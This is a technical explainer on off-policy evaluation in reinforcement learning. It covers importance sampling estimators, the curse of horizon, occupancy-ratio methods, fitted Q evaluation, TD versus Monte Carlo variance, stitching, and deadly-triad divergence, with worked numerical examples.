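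The target policy also has to be independent of the episodes used to evaluate it (Wang, 2021, *OPE in Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides). A policy trained on a log tends to favour actions that happened to turn out well in it, so an evaluator should set aside part of the log for evaluation.

### Per-decision and weighted forms

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every reward by the weight of the whole episode, including actions taken after the reward arrived. Those later actions can't have affected the reward, and their ratios average to 1, so leaving them out doesn't change the expected value. The per-decision estimate multiplies the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to that step:

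$$\hat v_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, w^{(i)}_{0:t}\, r^{(i)}_t, \qquad w_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{b(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

If the only reward comes at the last step, as in the corridor or a robot task scored by success, this equals the ordinary estimate.

Dropping ratios can increase variance. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the first step and -1 at the second, whatever the actions. Every undiscounted return is 0, so the ordinary estimate is always 0. The per-decision estimate gives the two rewards different weights, so they no longer cancel. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) constructed a two-step problem where the per-decision estimate has a variance of 0.24, against 0.12 for the ordinary one. They also proved that the per-decision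 variance is no higher when episode weights and weighted rewards are positively correlated, which they expect to be common when the target policy is close to optimal.

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat v_{\text{W}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This estimator is biased but consistent, meaning it converges to the right value as the log grows. The bias is easiest to see with a single episode, where the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged return. Its expected value is then the value of the behaviour policy.

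| Estimator | Weight on the reward at step $t$ | Divisor | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whole episode | Number of episodes | None |
| Per-decision | Steps 0 to $t$ | Number of episodes | None |
| Weighted | Whole episode | Sum of the episode weights | Shrinks as the log grows |
| Weighted per-decision | Steps 0 to $t$ | Sum of the weights at step $t$ | Shrinks as the log grows |

The bias is often small compared with the reduction in standard error. With 100 coin-tossing walks from S2, the ordinary estimate of the 0.8 policy's value has a standard error of 0.108, while the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.012 and a bias of about −0.001. Even running the target policy itself 100 times gives a larger standard error, 0.024, than the weighted estimate. The target policy fails only 6% of the time, so 100 of its walks contain about six failures, while 100 coin-tossing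 walks contain about 50. The coin-tossing walks are therefore more informative here, like those from the specially chosen behaviour policies in the previous section.

The weighted estimate is also a weighted average of observed returns, so it can't fall outside their range. The ordinary estimate can, since one successful walk in the corridor may count as 2.56 successes. Kallus and Uehara, in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of two advantages of weighting. They call the other stability, meaning that with the logged states and actions held fixed, the variance of the estimate is no greater than the variance of a return. This is narrower than either of the usual senses of the word. Ordinary importance sampling isn't stable in this sense, because a large weight multiplies the noise in the reward.

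Precup and colleagues compared these estimators on 100 randomly generated problems with two actions per state. The weighted form did much better than the ordinary form, but their weighted per-decision form did fairly poorly. Wang's slides reproduce a later judgement that weighted per-decision is the most practical of the four. The disagreement may arise because Precup and colleagues divided by one sum of weights over all steps, while the later version divides each step's rewards by that step's weights.

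### Effective sample size and the curse of horizon

Suppose every state offers two actions. The behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the target policy chooses the first with probability 0.9. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is

$$\tfrac12(1.8^2) + \tfrac12(0.2^2) = 1.64.$$

The ratios at different steps are independent here, so the mean squared weight of a 20-step episode is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

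Effective sample size converts this into a number of equally weighted episodes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]}.$$

The approximation holds for large logs. The effective sample size is $N$ if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one episode has nearly all the weight.

| Steps per episode | Mean squared weight | $N/\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$ for 10,000 episodes |
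|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who wants the equivalent of 100 equally weighted episodes needs about 14,000 logged episodes if each lasts 10 steps, and nearly 2 million if each lasts 20.

A typical 20-step episode in the log takes the first action 10 times and has a weight of about 0.00004. Under the target policy, 96% of episodes take it at least 16 times, but only 0.6% of logged episodes do, so on average 0.6% of the log accounts for 96% of the weight. An episode that takes the first action all 20 times has a weight of about 127,000. Such episodes appear about once in a million logged episodes but account for 12% of the total expected weight.

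The ordinary estimate is therefore usually much too low and very rarely enormous. It is unbiased only because these errors balance across all possible logs, so being unbiased doesn't make an estimate from a single log accurate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that, under mild conditions, the weighted return of an episode converges to zero with probability 1 as the horizon grows, even though its expected value remains correct. In the example, the typical weight is multiplied by 0.6 at every step.

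Effective sample size is a useful warning, but when computed from a log it can never fall below 1, and it is too high when the log happens to lack the episodes with the largest weights. It also ignores the returns, so it can understate the estimate's precision. In the corridor, 100 coin-tossing walks have an effective sample size of about 48, but their weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 390 rollouts of the target policy.

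Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, by analogy with the curse of dimensionality. Weighting usually reduces the variance but doesn't generally remove the exponential growth. When a few episodes have nearly all the weight, the weighted estimate is close to the average of those few returns, even if the log is large.

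Per-decision weights reduce variance, but often not enough. Suppose each of the 20 steps gives a reward of 0.05 regardless of the action, so the true value is 1. For a single episode, the ordinary estimate has a variance of about 19,800 and the per-decision estimate about 520. Discounting can limit how fast the variance grows with the number of steps, because it shrinks the rewards with the largest weights. A bound from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill implies that the per-decision variance in this example grows at most polynomially if γ is below about 0.78. At that discount, however, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by less than 0.1.

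The curse also makes it mostly impractical to reach a chosen precision by collecting more Monte Carlo episodes. When returns lie between 0 and 1 and episodes come from the target policy, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05 with 738 episodes. In the 20-step example, a weighted return can be as large as 127,000, so the same guarantee takes about 12 trillion episodes.

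The problem is much milder for short sequences of decisions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Off-policy Learning in Discrete MDPs*, Păduraru, Precup and colleagues (2012) used unnormalised weights to evaluate duck-hunting policies in a simulated population and found very large variance beyond a few steps. They suggest that poor performance is less apparent in clinical trials, where such weights are common, because trials often have only two or three stages. With the ratios above, the effective sample size of a three-stage trial would be about 23% of its patients.

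### Weights on state-action frequencies

The product of ratios compares the probabilities of whole episodes, but a policy's value depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d_D(s,a)$ be the corresponding share in the data. If the evaluator knew their ratio, each logged reward could have a single weight with no product over time:

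$$v = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\big[\omega(s,a)\,r\big], \qquad \omega(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}.$$

Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a ring of an odd number of states, where the two actions move clockwise and anticlockwise. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss and a policy that moves clockwise 90% of the time both spend equal time in every state in the long run. $\omega$ is therefore the one-step ratio of action probabilities, which is 1.8 for clockwise moves and 0.2 for anticlockwise moves. Its mean square is 1.64 regardless of the number of steps.

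More generally, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that, under some technical conditions, the variance of the estimated return grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the ratios are bounded and known exactly. Over short horizons, even exact frequency weights can give higher variance than ordinary importance sampling. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.32 with frequency weights and 0.23 with ordinary importance sampling.

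In practice the ratio is unknown, because the log contains no episodes from the target policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. Under the target policy's long-run frequencies, the flow into each state must match the time spent there. They write a state's weight as $w(s)$ and multiply it by the known action ratio. For the undiscounted long-run average, they then measure any imbalance with a test function $f$:

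$$L(w,f)=\mathbb{E}_{d_b}\!\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-w(s')\right)f(s')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation is over transitions in the behaviour policy's long-run data. The weights are correct, up to a constant factor, if and only if this quantity is zero for every $f$. The algorithm searches for the $f$ that gives the largest imbalance and adjusts $w$ to reduce it. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the resulting estimates improved as the logged trajectories became longer, while the usual importance sampling estimates got worse.

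This replaces a variance problem with an approximation problem. The test functions may be too limited to reveal an imbalance, and the chosen class of weights may not contain the right ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the largest imbalance bounds the error in the target policy's estimated value if the test functions include that policy's value function. The guarantee therefore depends on being able to represent the same function that bootstrapping methods try to learn. Unlike ordinary and per-decision importance sampling, frequency weights also need the recorded state to satisfy the Markov property, so they can't account for a robot's overheated gripper if the log doesn't record it.

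Several later methods, including DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE, estimate similar ratios. DualDICE doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so it can be used on many more logs. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) surveys this work and explains that methods based on test functions generally need strong assumptions about how the class of ratios and the class of test functions fit together.

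FORE estimates the ratio without test functions. It starts with a guess, computes the visit frequencies that would follow after one more step of the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution, fits a new ratio to the result, and repeats. This is a form of bootstrapping, applied to visit frequencies instead of rewards. With full coverage and exact calculations, each pass multiplies the error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, by at most γ. For FORE to converge to the right answer, the class of ratios must contain the true one. This assumption about the learned function is weaker than those of earlier methods, but collecting more data doesn't make it true.

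### When the action probabilities are unknown

If the log doesn't include the behaviour policy's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by counting how often each action follows each state, or by training a classifier. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimated probabilities often give a lower mean squared error than the true ones, provided the estimates come from the same episodes that the evaluator reweights.

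Suppose a uniform policy chooses between two actions in 100 one-step episodes. The first action always returns 1 and the second always returns 0. The target policy chooses the first with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9. If the first action happens to appear 60 times, ordinary importance sampling with the true probability of 0.5 weights each of those episodes by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is then 60 × 1.8 / 100 = 1.08, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 1. Using the observed frequency of 0.6 instead changes the weight to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the estimate is exactly 0.9. Estimating the probabilities corrects for the chance surplus of first actions, but not for luck in the environment's transitions or rewards.

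Hanna and colleagues prove that this estimator is biased but consistent if the class of candidate policies includes the true behaviour policy. Under the same condition, its variance in large samples is no higher than that of the estimator that uses the true probabilities. They warn that a very flexible model can overfit the logged actions and increase the variance, and recommend using separate validation data to choose the model.

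Systematic errors are more dangerous, because they compound in the same way as the weights. If a model underestimates the probability of every logged action by 5%, the weight is 2.8 times too large after 20 steps and about 170 times too large after 100. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias from such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. Pooling logs from different policies makes these errors likely. If half the walkers always step up and half always step down, a model given only the current square may assign each direction a probability of 50% for every walker. To distinguish the two groups, the model also needs the earlier actions in each walk as inputs.

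### Clipping large weights

A simpler way to handle extreme weights is to cap them, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. This reduces variance but adds bias, because it removes weight from the episodes that most resemble the target policy's behaviour.

Suppose every episode in the 20-step example returns 1, so the true value is 1. Capping the weights at 100 reduces the variance of a single weighted return from about 19,800 to about 15, but it also lowers the expected estimate to 0.26. The clipped estimate has lower mean squared error for logs of up to about 36,000 episodes. This is mostly because the unclipped estimate is so poor, as 0.26 is hardly a useful estimate of 1.

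Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights would fix this example, where all the returns are equal. In general, though, lowering the cap $c$ makes the weights more alike and pulls the normalised estimate towards the behaviour policy's value. With a low enough cap, all the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain average of the logged returns. The choice of $c$ therefore sets a compromise between the two policies' values, and the resulting error is hard to estimate from the log alone. Doubly robust estimators instead use a learned Q-function to reduce the part of the return that the weights have to correct.

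Where coverage fails altogether, an evaluator may only be able to bound the policy's value. Van der Laan and Kallus adapt FORE to count only the reward that the target policy would collect before its first state-action pair outside the data. If rewards can't be negative, this is a lower bound on the policy's true value. It can be enough to show that a policy clears a safety threshold, although the estimate is subject to errors in the fitted ratio and in the classifier that decides which pairs the data cover.

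## Fitting a Q-function by bootstrapping, and why its variance is lower

Importance sampling corrects a whole episode at once, so the ratios for all its steps multiply together. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) instead learns the target policy's Q-function from single logged steps and uses its own predictions for everything that comes later, so it doesn't need these ratios. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed FQE in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check from old data alone whether a new policy would meet constraints such as keeping a simulated car in its lane.

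### The algorithm

The inputs are $n$ logged transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$, a discount factor $\gamma$, the target policy $\pi$, and a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as tables or neural networks of a certain size. The last step also needs a sample of $M$ starting states.

1. Choose any initial function $Q_0$, for example zero everywhere.
2. Compute a target for each transition from the reward and the previous function's prediction for the next state:
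$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a').$$
If the episode ended at this step, the target is just $r_i$.
3. Fit the next function to these targets by ordinary regression:
$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(s_i, a_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k = K$.
5. Average the final predictions over the starting states, using the target policy's probabilities for the first action:
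$$\hat v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s_0^{(j)})\,Q_K(s_0^{(j)}, a).$$

Le and colleagues wrote the algorithm for costs and for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The sum over next actions in step 2 follows *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The average in step 5 follows *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020).

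Step 2 lets FQE evaluate a policy that didn't collect the data. The logged action $a_i$ is only an input to the regression, and the next action comes from the target policy, not the behaviour policy. Replacing the sum over next actions with a maximum gives fitted Q iteration, which estimates the value of the best policy instead.

In the corridor, FQE can evaluate the 0.8 policy from a log of coin-tossing walks. With $Q_0 = 0$ and no discounting, the first pass gives stepping down from S3 a value of 1 and leaves everything else at 0. The second pass gives stepping down from S2 a value of 0.8, the target policy's chance of then stepping down from S3. The estimate for S2 is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

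| Passes | Estimated value of S2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.845 |
| 6 | 0.910 |
| 8 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.941 |

Each pass extends the estimate by one step, so after $k$ passes it is the reward that the policy would collect in its first $k$ steps. With discounting and exact regressions, a pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, shrinking this error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 459 passes, the same as the rollout length calculated earlier for that discount.

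FQE looks better in the corridor than it would in most real environments. A step down from S2 always leads to S3, so FQE needs only one example of each of the six state-action pairs to get the exact answer, and two walks can contain all six. The weighted importance sampling estimate from 100 walks still had a standard error of about 0.012. All the randomness in this problem comes from the walkers' choices, which FQE replaces with the target policy's known probabilities. In most real environments, the outcomes of actions are also random, and FQE can only average over that randomness.

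### What the log has to contain

FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities or complete episodes. It uses each transition separately, so the log can consist of fragments of episodes, and an evaluator can shuffle the transitions without changing the result.

Pooling logs from different policies does no harm either, if the state description is good enough. Monte Carlo regression on the earlier mixture of 100 walkers going down from S2 and 100 going up from S3 gave values that no policy could have. One-step TD learning on the same log gives 0 for S1, 1/3 for S2 and 2/3 for S3. These are the true values of a policy that tosses a coin in S2 and S3 and steps up from S1, matching the pooled walkers' average behavior in each square.

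In exchange, FQE needs the Markov property, good coverage, and a function class that can represent the values at every pass. If coverage or representation fails, the estimates can be badly wrong or even diverge.

If FQE stores the Q-function in a table and makes enough passes over the log, it gives the target policy's value in an environment where every transition and reward occurs exactly as often as it does in the log. Kostrikov and Nachum point out that this is equivalent to building a model from the log and evaluating the policy in that model. The estimate is biased when the log is finite, because a policy's value is generally not a linear function of the transition probabilities.

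For example, a machine might earn 1 each time it works and stop permanently the first time it fails. If it works with probability 0.5 and γ is 0.9, its value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or 0.91. FQE puts the observed success rate into the same formula. A rate of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.24 and a rate of 0.8 gives 2.86, so the overestimates outweigh the underestimates. Over all possible logs of 10 attempts, the average estimate is 1.08. With 100 attempts it is 0.92, so this kind of bias shrinks as the log grows.

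Error bars are harder to get for FQE than for a plain average. Kostrikov and Nachum resample the original log with replacement to make many new logs of the same size, run FQE on each, and use the spread of the results as a confidence interval. They prove that the intervals become accurate as the log grows if every state-action pair that the target policy reaches has at least some fixed minimum probability in the data. They acknowledge that this condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous. The intervals tend to be too narrow on small logs, so the researchers add noise to the rewards to compensate. An evaluator who uses FQE can therefore report an interval but, unlike with rollouts, can't work out beforehand how many transitions will bring the error below 2 points.

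FQE also estimates only the mean return. With a log of complete on-policy returns, we can directly measure how often a policy does very badly, but FQE has to be extended to learn the whole distribution. Hong and colleagues do this by replacing the numerical target with a predicted distribution of returns. The regression then needs a measure of distance between distributions, and some common ones, including total variation distance, work poorly.

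### A hundred web pages and one checkout

Suppose each of the 100 pages in Cheikhi and Russo's example gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of the visitors click through to the shared checkout, and 5% of those buy something. The value of a page is its sale rate, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so a typical page makes five sales.

Direct averaging estimates each page's value from its own five or so sales. The standard error is

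$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

which is about 45% of the value. TD multiplies the page's click rate by the sale rate at checkout. The click rate comes from the page's own 1,000 visitors and has a relative standard error of 9.5%. The sale rate at checkout comes from the 10,000 people who arrived from any page, and its relative standard error is only 4.4%. Together they give

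$$\sqrt{0.095^2 + 0.044^2} \approx 0.10,$$

or about 10%. The variance is about 18 times lower, so direct averaging would need around 18,000 visitors per page to be as precise.

The difference matters just as much for choosing between pages. If one page has a click rate of 12% and another 10%, direct averaging ranks the better page first only about 62% of the time, counting half of the ties as correct. TD does so about 92% of the time, because its ranking depends only on the click rates, which are much easier to measure than sales.

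All this depends on people at the checkout behaving the same way whichever page they came from. Cheikhi and Russo warn that TD is biased if they don't. Suppose one page explains the product so well that 10% of its visitors who reach the checkout buy, instead of 5%. The page's true value is then 0.01. The pooled sale rate at checkout is 5.05%, so TD's estimate for the page converges to 0.00505, about half the true value. Direct averaging is noisy but converges to 0.01. Its mean squared error for this page is lower than TD's once each page has had about 400 visitors.

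Averaged over all 100 pages, TD's mean squared error at 1,000 visitors is still less than a ninth of Monte Carlo's. An evaluator who looked only at average error would choose TD and miss that one page is twice as good as the rest.

### Checking for missing history

The state description here leaves out relevant history, as it did with the robot's overheated gripper. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use the resulting disagreement between TD and Monte Carlo to test for this problem. They prove that, with exact calculations, the two methods give identical values whenever the Markov property holds. In a broad class of problems where it fails, the values almost always differ.

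Their example is a T-shaped maze. The starting square is blue or red with equal probability, and its colour determines whether the reward is up or down at the junction. The corridor squares all look alike. Suppose blue means up, the correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns 0, and the policy always turns up. Without discounting, Monte Carlo correctly gives the blue start a value of 1 and the red start a value of 0. The junction looks the same in both cases, so one-step TD gives it a single value of 0.5 and passes that back to both starts.

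The test is less useful when data are scarce, which is when TD is most attractive. With 1,000 visitors per page, the unusual page would make 10 sales on average while TD predicts five, but about three of the other 99 pages would also make 10 or more by luck. With 10,000 visitors per page, the unusual page would make about 100 sales and the others about 50, give or take seven, so it would be easy to spot.

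The comparison also requires both methods to evaluate the same policy. If the log comes from a policy other than the target, FQE and Monte Carlo regression estimate the values of different policies and will disagree even if the state description is perfect. The evaluator can avoid this by using both methods to estimate the behaviour policy's value, but a log pooled from several policies may then fail the test only because the state doesn't record which policy was acting.

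### How much pooling saves

Cheikhi and Russo proved two results about the size of TD's advantage. Both apply when the values are stored in a table, there are finitely many states with the Markov property, and the data contain a large number of independent episodes from the policy being evaluated.

The first result compares errors in the value of a single state $s$. Let $N(s')$ be the number of visits to state $s'$ in an episode, and let $N(s \to s')$ count only the visits that come after the episode has reached $s$. The coupling coefficient is

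$$C(s,s') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s \to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]}.$$

It is the share of the data about $s'$ that comes from episodes that had already passed through $s$. The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient is a weighted average of these shares,

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s'), \qquad \mu_s(s') \propto \mathbb{E}[N(s') \mid S_0 = s]\;\mathrm{Var}\big[R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s'\big],$$

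with most weight on states that often follow $s$ and that add a lot of randomness to the return. The theorem is that this coefficient equals the ratio of the two mean squared errors in the limit:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\mathrm{TD}}(s) - V(s))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\mathrm{MC}}(s) - V(s))^2\big]} = C(s).$$

For one of the web pages, the click accounts for 4.5% of the randomness in the return and the purchase decision for the other 95.5%. All the data about the page's click rate come from its own visitors, but only 1% of the data about the checkout do. The coefficient is therefore 0.045 × 1 + 0.955 × 0.01, or about 0.055, which matches the 18-fold reduction found above. The coefficient can't exceed 1, so under these assumptions TD is never less accurate than Monte Carlo on a large enough log.

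The second result concerns the difference between the values of two states, $V(s) - V(s')$. Cheikhi and Russo call this an advantage, which is a slightly different use of the word from Q minus V. If the starting state includes the first action, the difference compares two actions. The trajectory crossing time $H(s,s')$ is the expected number of steps before a path from one state reaches somewhere that a path from the other has already been, when the random paths are paired so that they cross as early as possible. Writing $\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{TD}}$ for TD's estimate of the difference and $\Delta$ for its true value, they proved that

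$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{TD}} - \Delta)^2\big] \le \frac{2\,\sigma_{\max}^2}{\min\big(\Pr[s \in \tau],\,\Pr[s' \in \tau]\big)}\; H(s,s').$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest one-step variance in any state, and $\Pr[s \in \tau]$ is the probability that an episode visits $s$. For Monte Carlo, the corresponding error grows with the full episode length, at least when no episode visits both states and every step adds some randomness.

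When the paths from two states cross, TD uses the same estimate for everything after that point. That estimate may be badly wrong, but it cancels when one state's value is subtracted from the other's. Monte Carlo uses separate episodes for the two states, so the noise from the rest of each episode remains in the difference.

Cheikhi and Russo simulated a chain of layers, each with five states. Every step moves to a random state in the next layer and earns a noisy reward. They varied the length of the chain up to 120 steps, gave both TD and Monte Carlo 2,000 trajectories, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. At 120 steps, TD's mean squared error in estimating the value of a starting state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. The theorem predicts roughly this ratio if the five starting states are equally common, because each then supplies about a fifth of the data about any later state.

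TD's mean squared error for the difference in value between two starting states was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Monte Carlo's error grew in proportion to the length of the chain, while TD's stayed constant. In terms of standard error, TD's improvement was about 2.2 times for values and up to 10 times for differences. Bootstrapping therefore helps more with comparing two actions than with estimating the value itself.

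### When the gain disappears

TD can pool data across starting states only if their paths meet before the end of the episode. In another simulation, Cheikhi and Russo varied how many steps the paths stayed separate before merging. TD's advantage shrank as the paths merged later, and when they merged only at the end, TD and Monte Carlo gave exactly the same estimates.

A very detailed state description has the same effect. If the shop records each visitor's state as "came from page 37 and reached the checkout", the 100 checkout states share no data and TD gives the same answer as direct averaging. This removes the bias for the unusual page but loses the 18-fold reduction in variance for every page. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to choose a description that omits as much as possible without causing bias.

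Bootstrapping replaces the noisy remainder of the episode with a prediction, but that prediction also comes from noisy data, so the replacement alone doesn't explain the lower variance. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates*, observe that if TD starts from perfectly correct values, its updates can only add variance. For a version of TD that draws the same number of fresh trajectories from every state in each round, they prove that the long-run variance is no higher than Monte Carlo's. They attribute the improvement to averaging over next states whose errors are largely independent. If every trajectory leads to the same next state, all the targets contain the same error, and averaging them doesn't reduce it.

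This result seems opposite to the checkout example, where a single shared next state produces the whole benefit, because the data are spread differently in the two cases. Pan and Schölkopf give each state the same number of samples, so a shared state is no better known than any other. In a log, which is the more relevant case for offline evaluation, a state that many paths pass through has more data than the states before it.

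Neither analysis covers a log from a different policy, where bootstrapping can reduce variance much more. In the earlier 20-step example, importance sampling left 10,000 logged episodes with an effective sample size of less than one. Suppose that the state is the step number and that each reward has the same amount of independent noise. FQE then only has to estimate the average reward for each action at each step. In a large log, its variance is 1.64 times what it would be with data from the target policy, whether the episodes last 20 steps or 200, so 10,000 logged episodes give about the same precision as 6,100 from the target policy. The mismatch between the policies raises the variance by the same factor at every step. FQE adds the variances from each step, so the total rises by that same factor, whereas importance sampling multiplies the factors together.

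### Stitching

Bootstrapping can also evaluate behaviour that no single episode in the log contains, by joining parts of different episodes, which is called stitching. A corridor log might contain only two walks. One starts at S1, steps down to S2, goes back up to S1 and leaves at the top, with a return of 0. The other starts at S2 and goes straight down to the reward, so neither walk goes from S1 to the bottom.

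For a policy that always steps down, the value of S1 is 1, and FQE finds it by combining the two walks. The first walk shows that stepping down from S1 leads to S2, and the second shows what happens from there. Monte Carlo regression gives stepping down from S1 a value of 0, the only return observed after that step. Importance sampling can't recover the value either, because the target policy would never have gone back up, so the walk from S1 has a weight of zero.

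This kind of stitching needs the two walks to share a square. Paths in a continuous, high-dimensional environment almost never pass through exactly the same state twice. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compare an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. In such environments, stitching relies on a network giving similar values to similar states, and a network trained on complete returns might do that too.

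They tested this with an agent that carries boxes to target positions on a small grid. In one task, the agent learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of a 6 × 6 grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which required combining two moves it had learned. In the other task, the agent trained with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. They measured success rates for both TD and Monte Carlo methods over five random seeds.

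On the diagonal task with one box, DQN, a TD method, succeeded almost every time in training and on the new journeys, while the two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the new journeys. DQN's success rate fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. This was partly because the agent sometimes dropped a box in the wrong quarter, which created an arrangement it had never encountered in training.

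The second task was easier for Monte Carlo. After training on moving two of three boxes on a 5 × 5 grid, most of the methods did almost as well when they had to move all three. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of DQN, probably because it explored poorly. Contrastive RL, another Monte Carlo method, also did well with four boxes after training on moving three. Larger critics helped both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced networks of two hidden layers of 256 units with residual networks of eight layers of 1,024 units, and found that size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. In the abstract of a later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, they no longer rank size above the choice of method, and report that TD is slightly better at stitching but that the gap narrows as networks grow.

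The results don't show that large networks make bootstrapping unnecessary. The comparison of network sizes used only the second task, so it is unclear whether a larger network would have let Monte Carlo catch up on the diagonal task, where TD had its clearest advantage. The environment was also a simple grid with six actions, and it gave a reward only for complete success.

Offline evaluation poses a more basic problem. These agents collected 500 million transitions of their own during training, and the experiments measured how often they succeeded, not how accurately their critics predicted returns. A network can fill in values for combinations missing from its data, as happened with the extra box. But in the two-walk corridor, the log contains a return of 0 for stepping down from S1, while the correct value for the target policy is 1. A larger network trained on complete returns would only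 fit the 0 more closely.

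## How bootstrapped estimates become biased or diverge

FQE did well in the corridor and the web shop because a table stored every value separately and the log covered everything that mattered. Most real problems need a network or another formula that produces many values from shared parameters, and their logs have gaps. Under those conditions, bootstrapping can converge to wrong values or fail to converge.

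### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces divergence with a simple example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The value function multiplies a single adjustable weight $w$ by a fixed feature of each state, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The estimates are therefore $w$ and $2w$, and both are correct when $w = 0$.

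Suppose γ is 0.99 and 99% of the logged transitions start in state 1. Every transition ends in state 2, so every bootstrapped target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. FQE picks the new weight $w'$ that minimises

$$0.99\,(w' - 1.98w)^2 + 0.01\,(2w' - 1.98w)^2,$$

and the solution is

$$w' = \frac{1.01 \times 1.98}{1.03}\,w \approx 1.94\,w.$$

Starting from $w = 1$, the weight is about 761 after ten passes, although every reward in the log is 0. Starting from exactly 0 would hide the problem only until noise in the rewards moved the weight. Each later pass would then nearly double the error. Regression on observed returns gives $w = 0$ at once, because all the returns are 0.

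Removing any one part of the deadly triad stops the divergence. There are no actions to choose here, so "data from another policy" means that the log contains the states in the wrong proportions. A 100-step episode that starts in state 1 spends one step there and 99 in state 2.

| Version of the example | Effect of each pass on the estimates |
|---|---|
| Original | Multiplies them by 1.94 |
| 1% of the log starts in state 1, as in a 100-step episode | Multiplies them by 0.992 |
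| A table replaces the single weight | Multiplies them by 0.99 after the first pass |
| Full returns replace bootstrapped targets | Sets them to 0 immediately |

At this discount, FQE diverges when more than about 4% of the logged transitions start in state 1. It would converge on a million transitions in the right proportions, but adding about 30,000 perfectly accurate transitions from state 1 would make it diverge.

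The targets in Monte Carlo regression don't change during training, so the loss function doesn't either. Training is stable in the sense that a small enough gradient step can't increase the loss, though the targets can still be wrong. If every observed return were too high by 1, the learned weight would be 0.98 instead of 0, but further training wouldn't change it.

### Divergence in neural networks

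Neural networks are more flexible than a single weight, which sometimes keeps the estimates from diverging. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more adjustable parameter to the two-state example, the estimates grew at first but then returned to 0.

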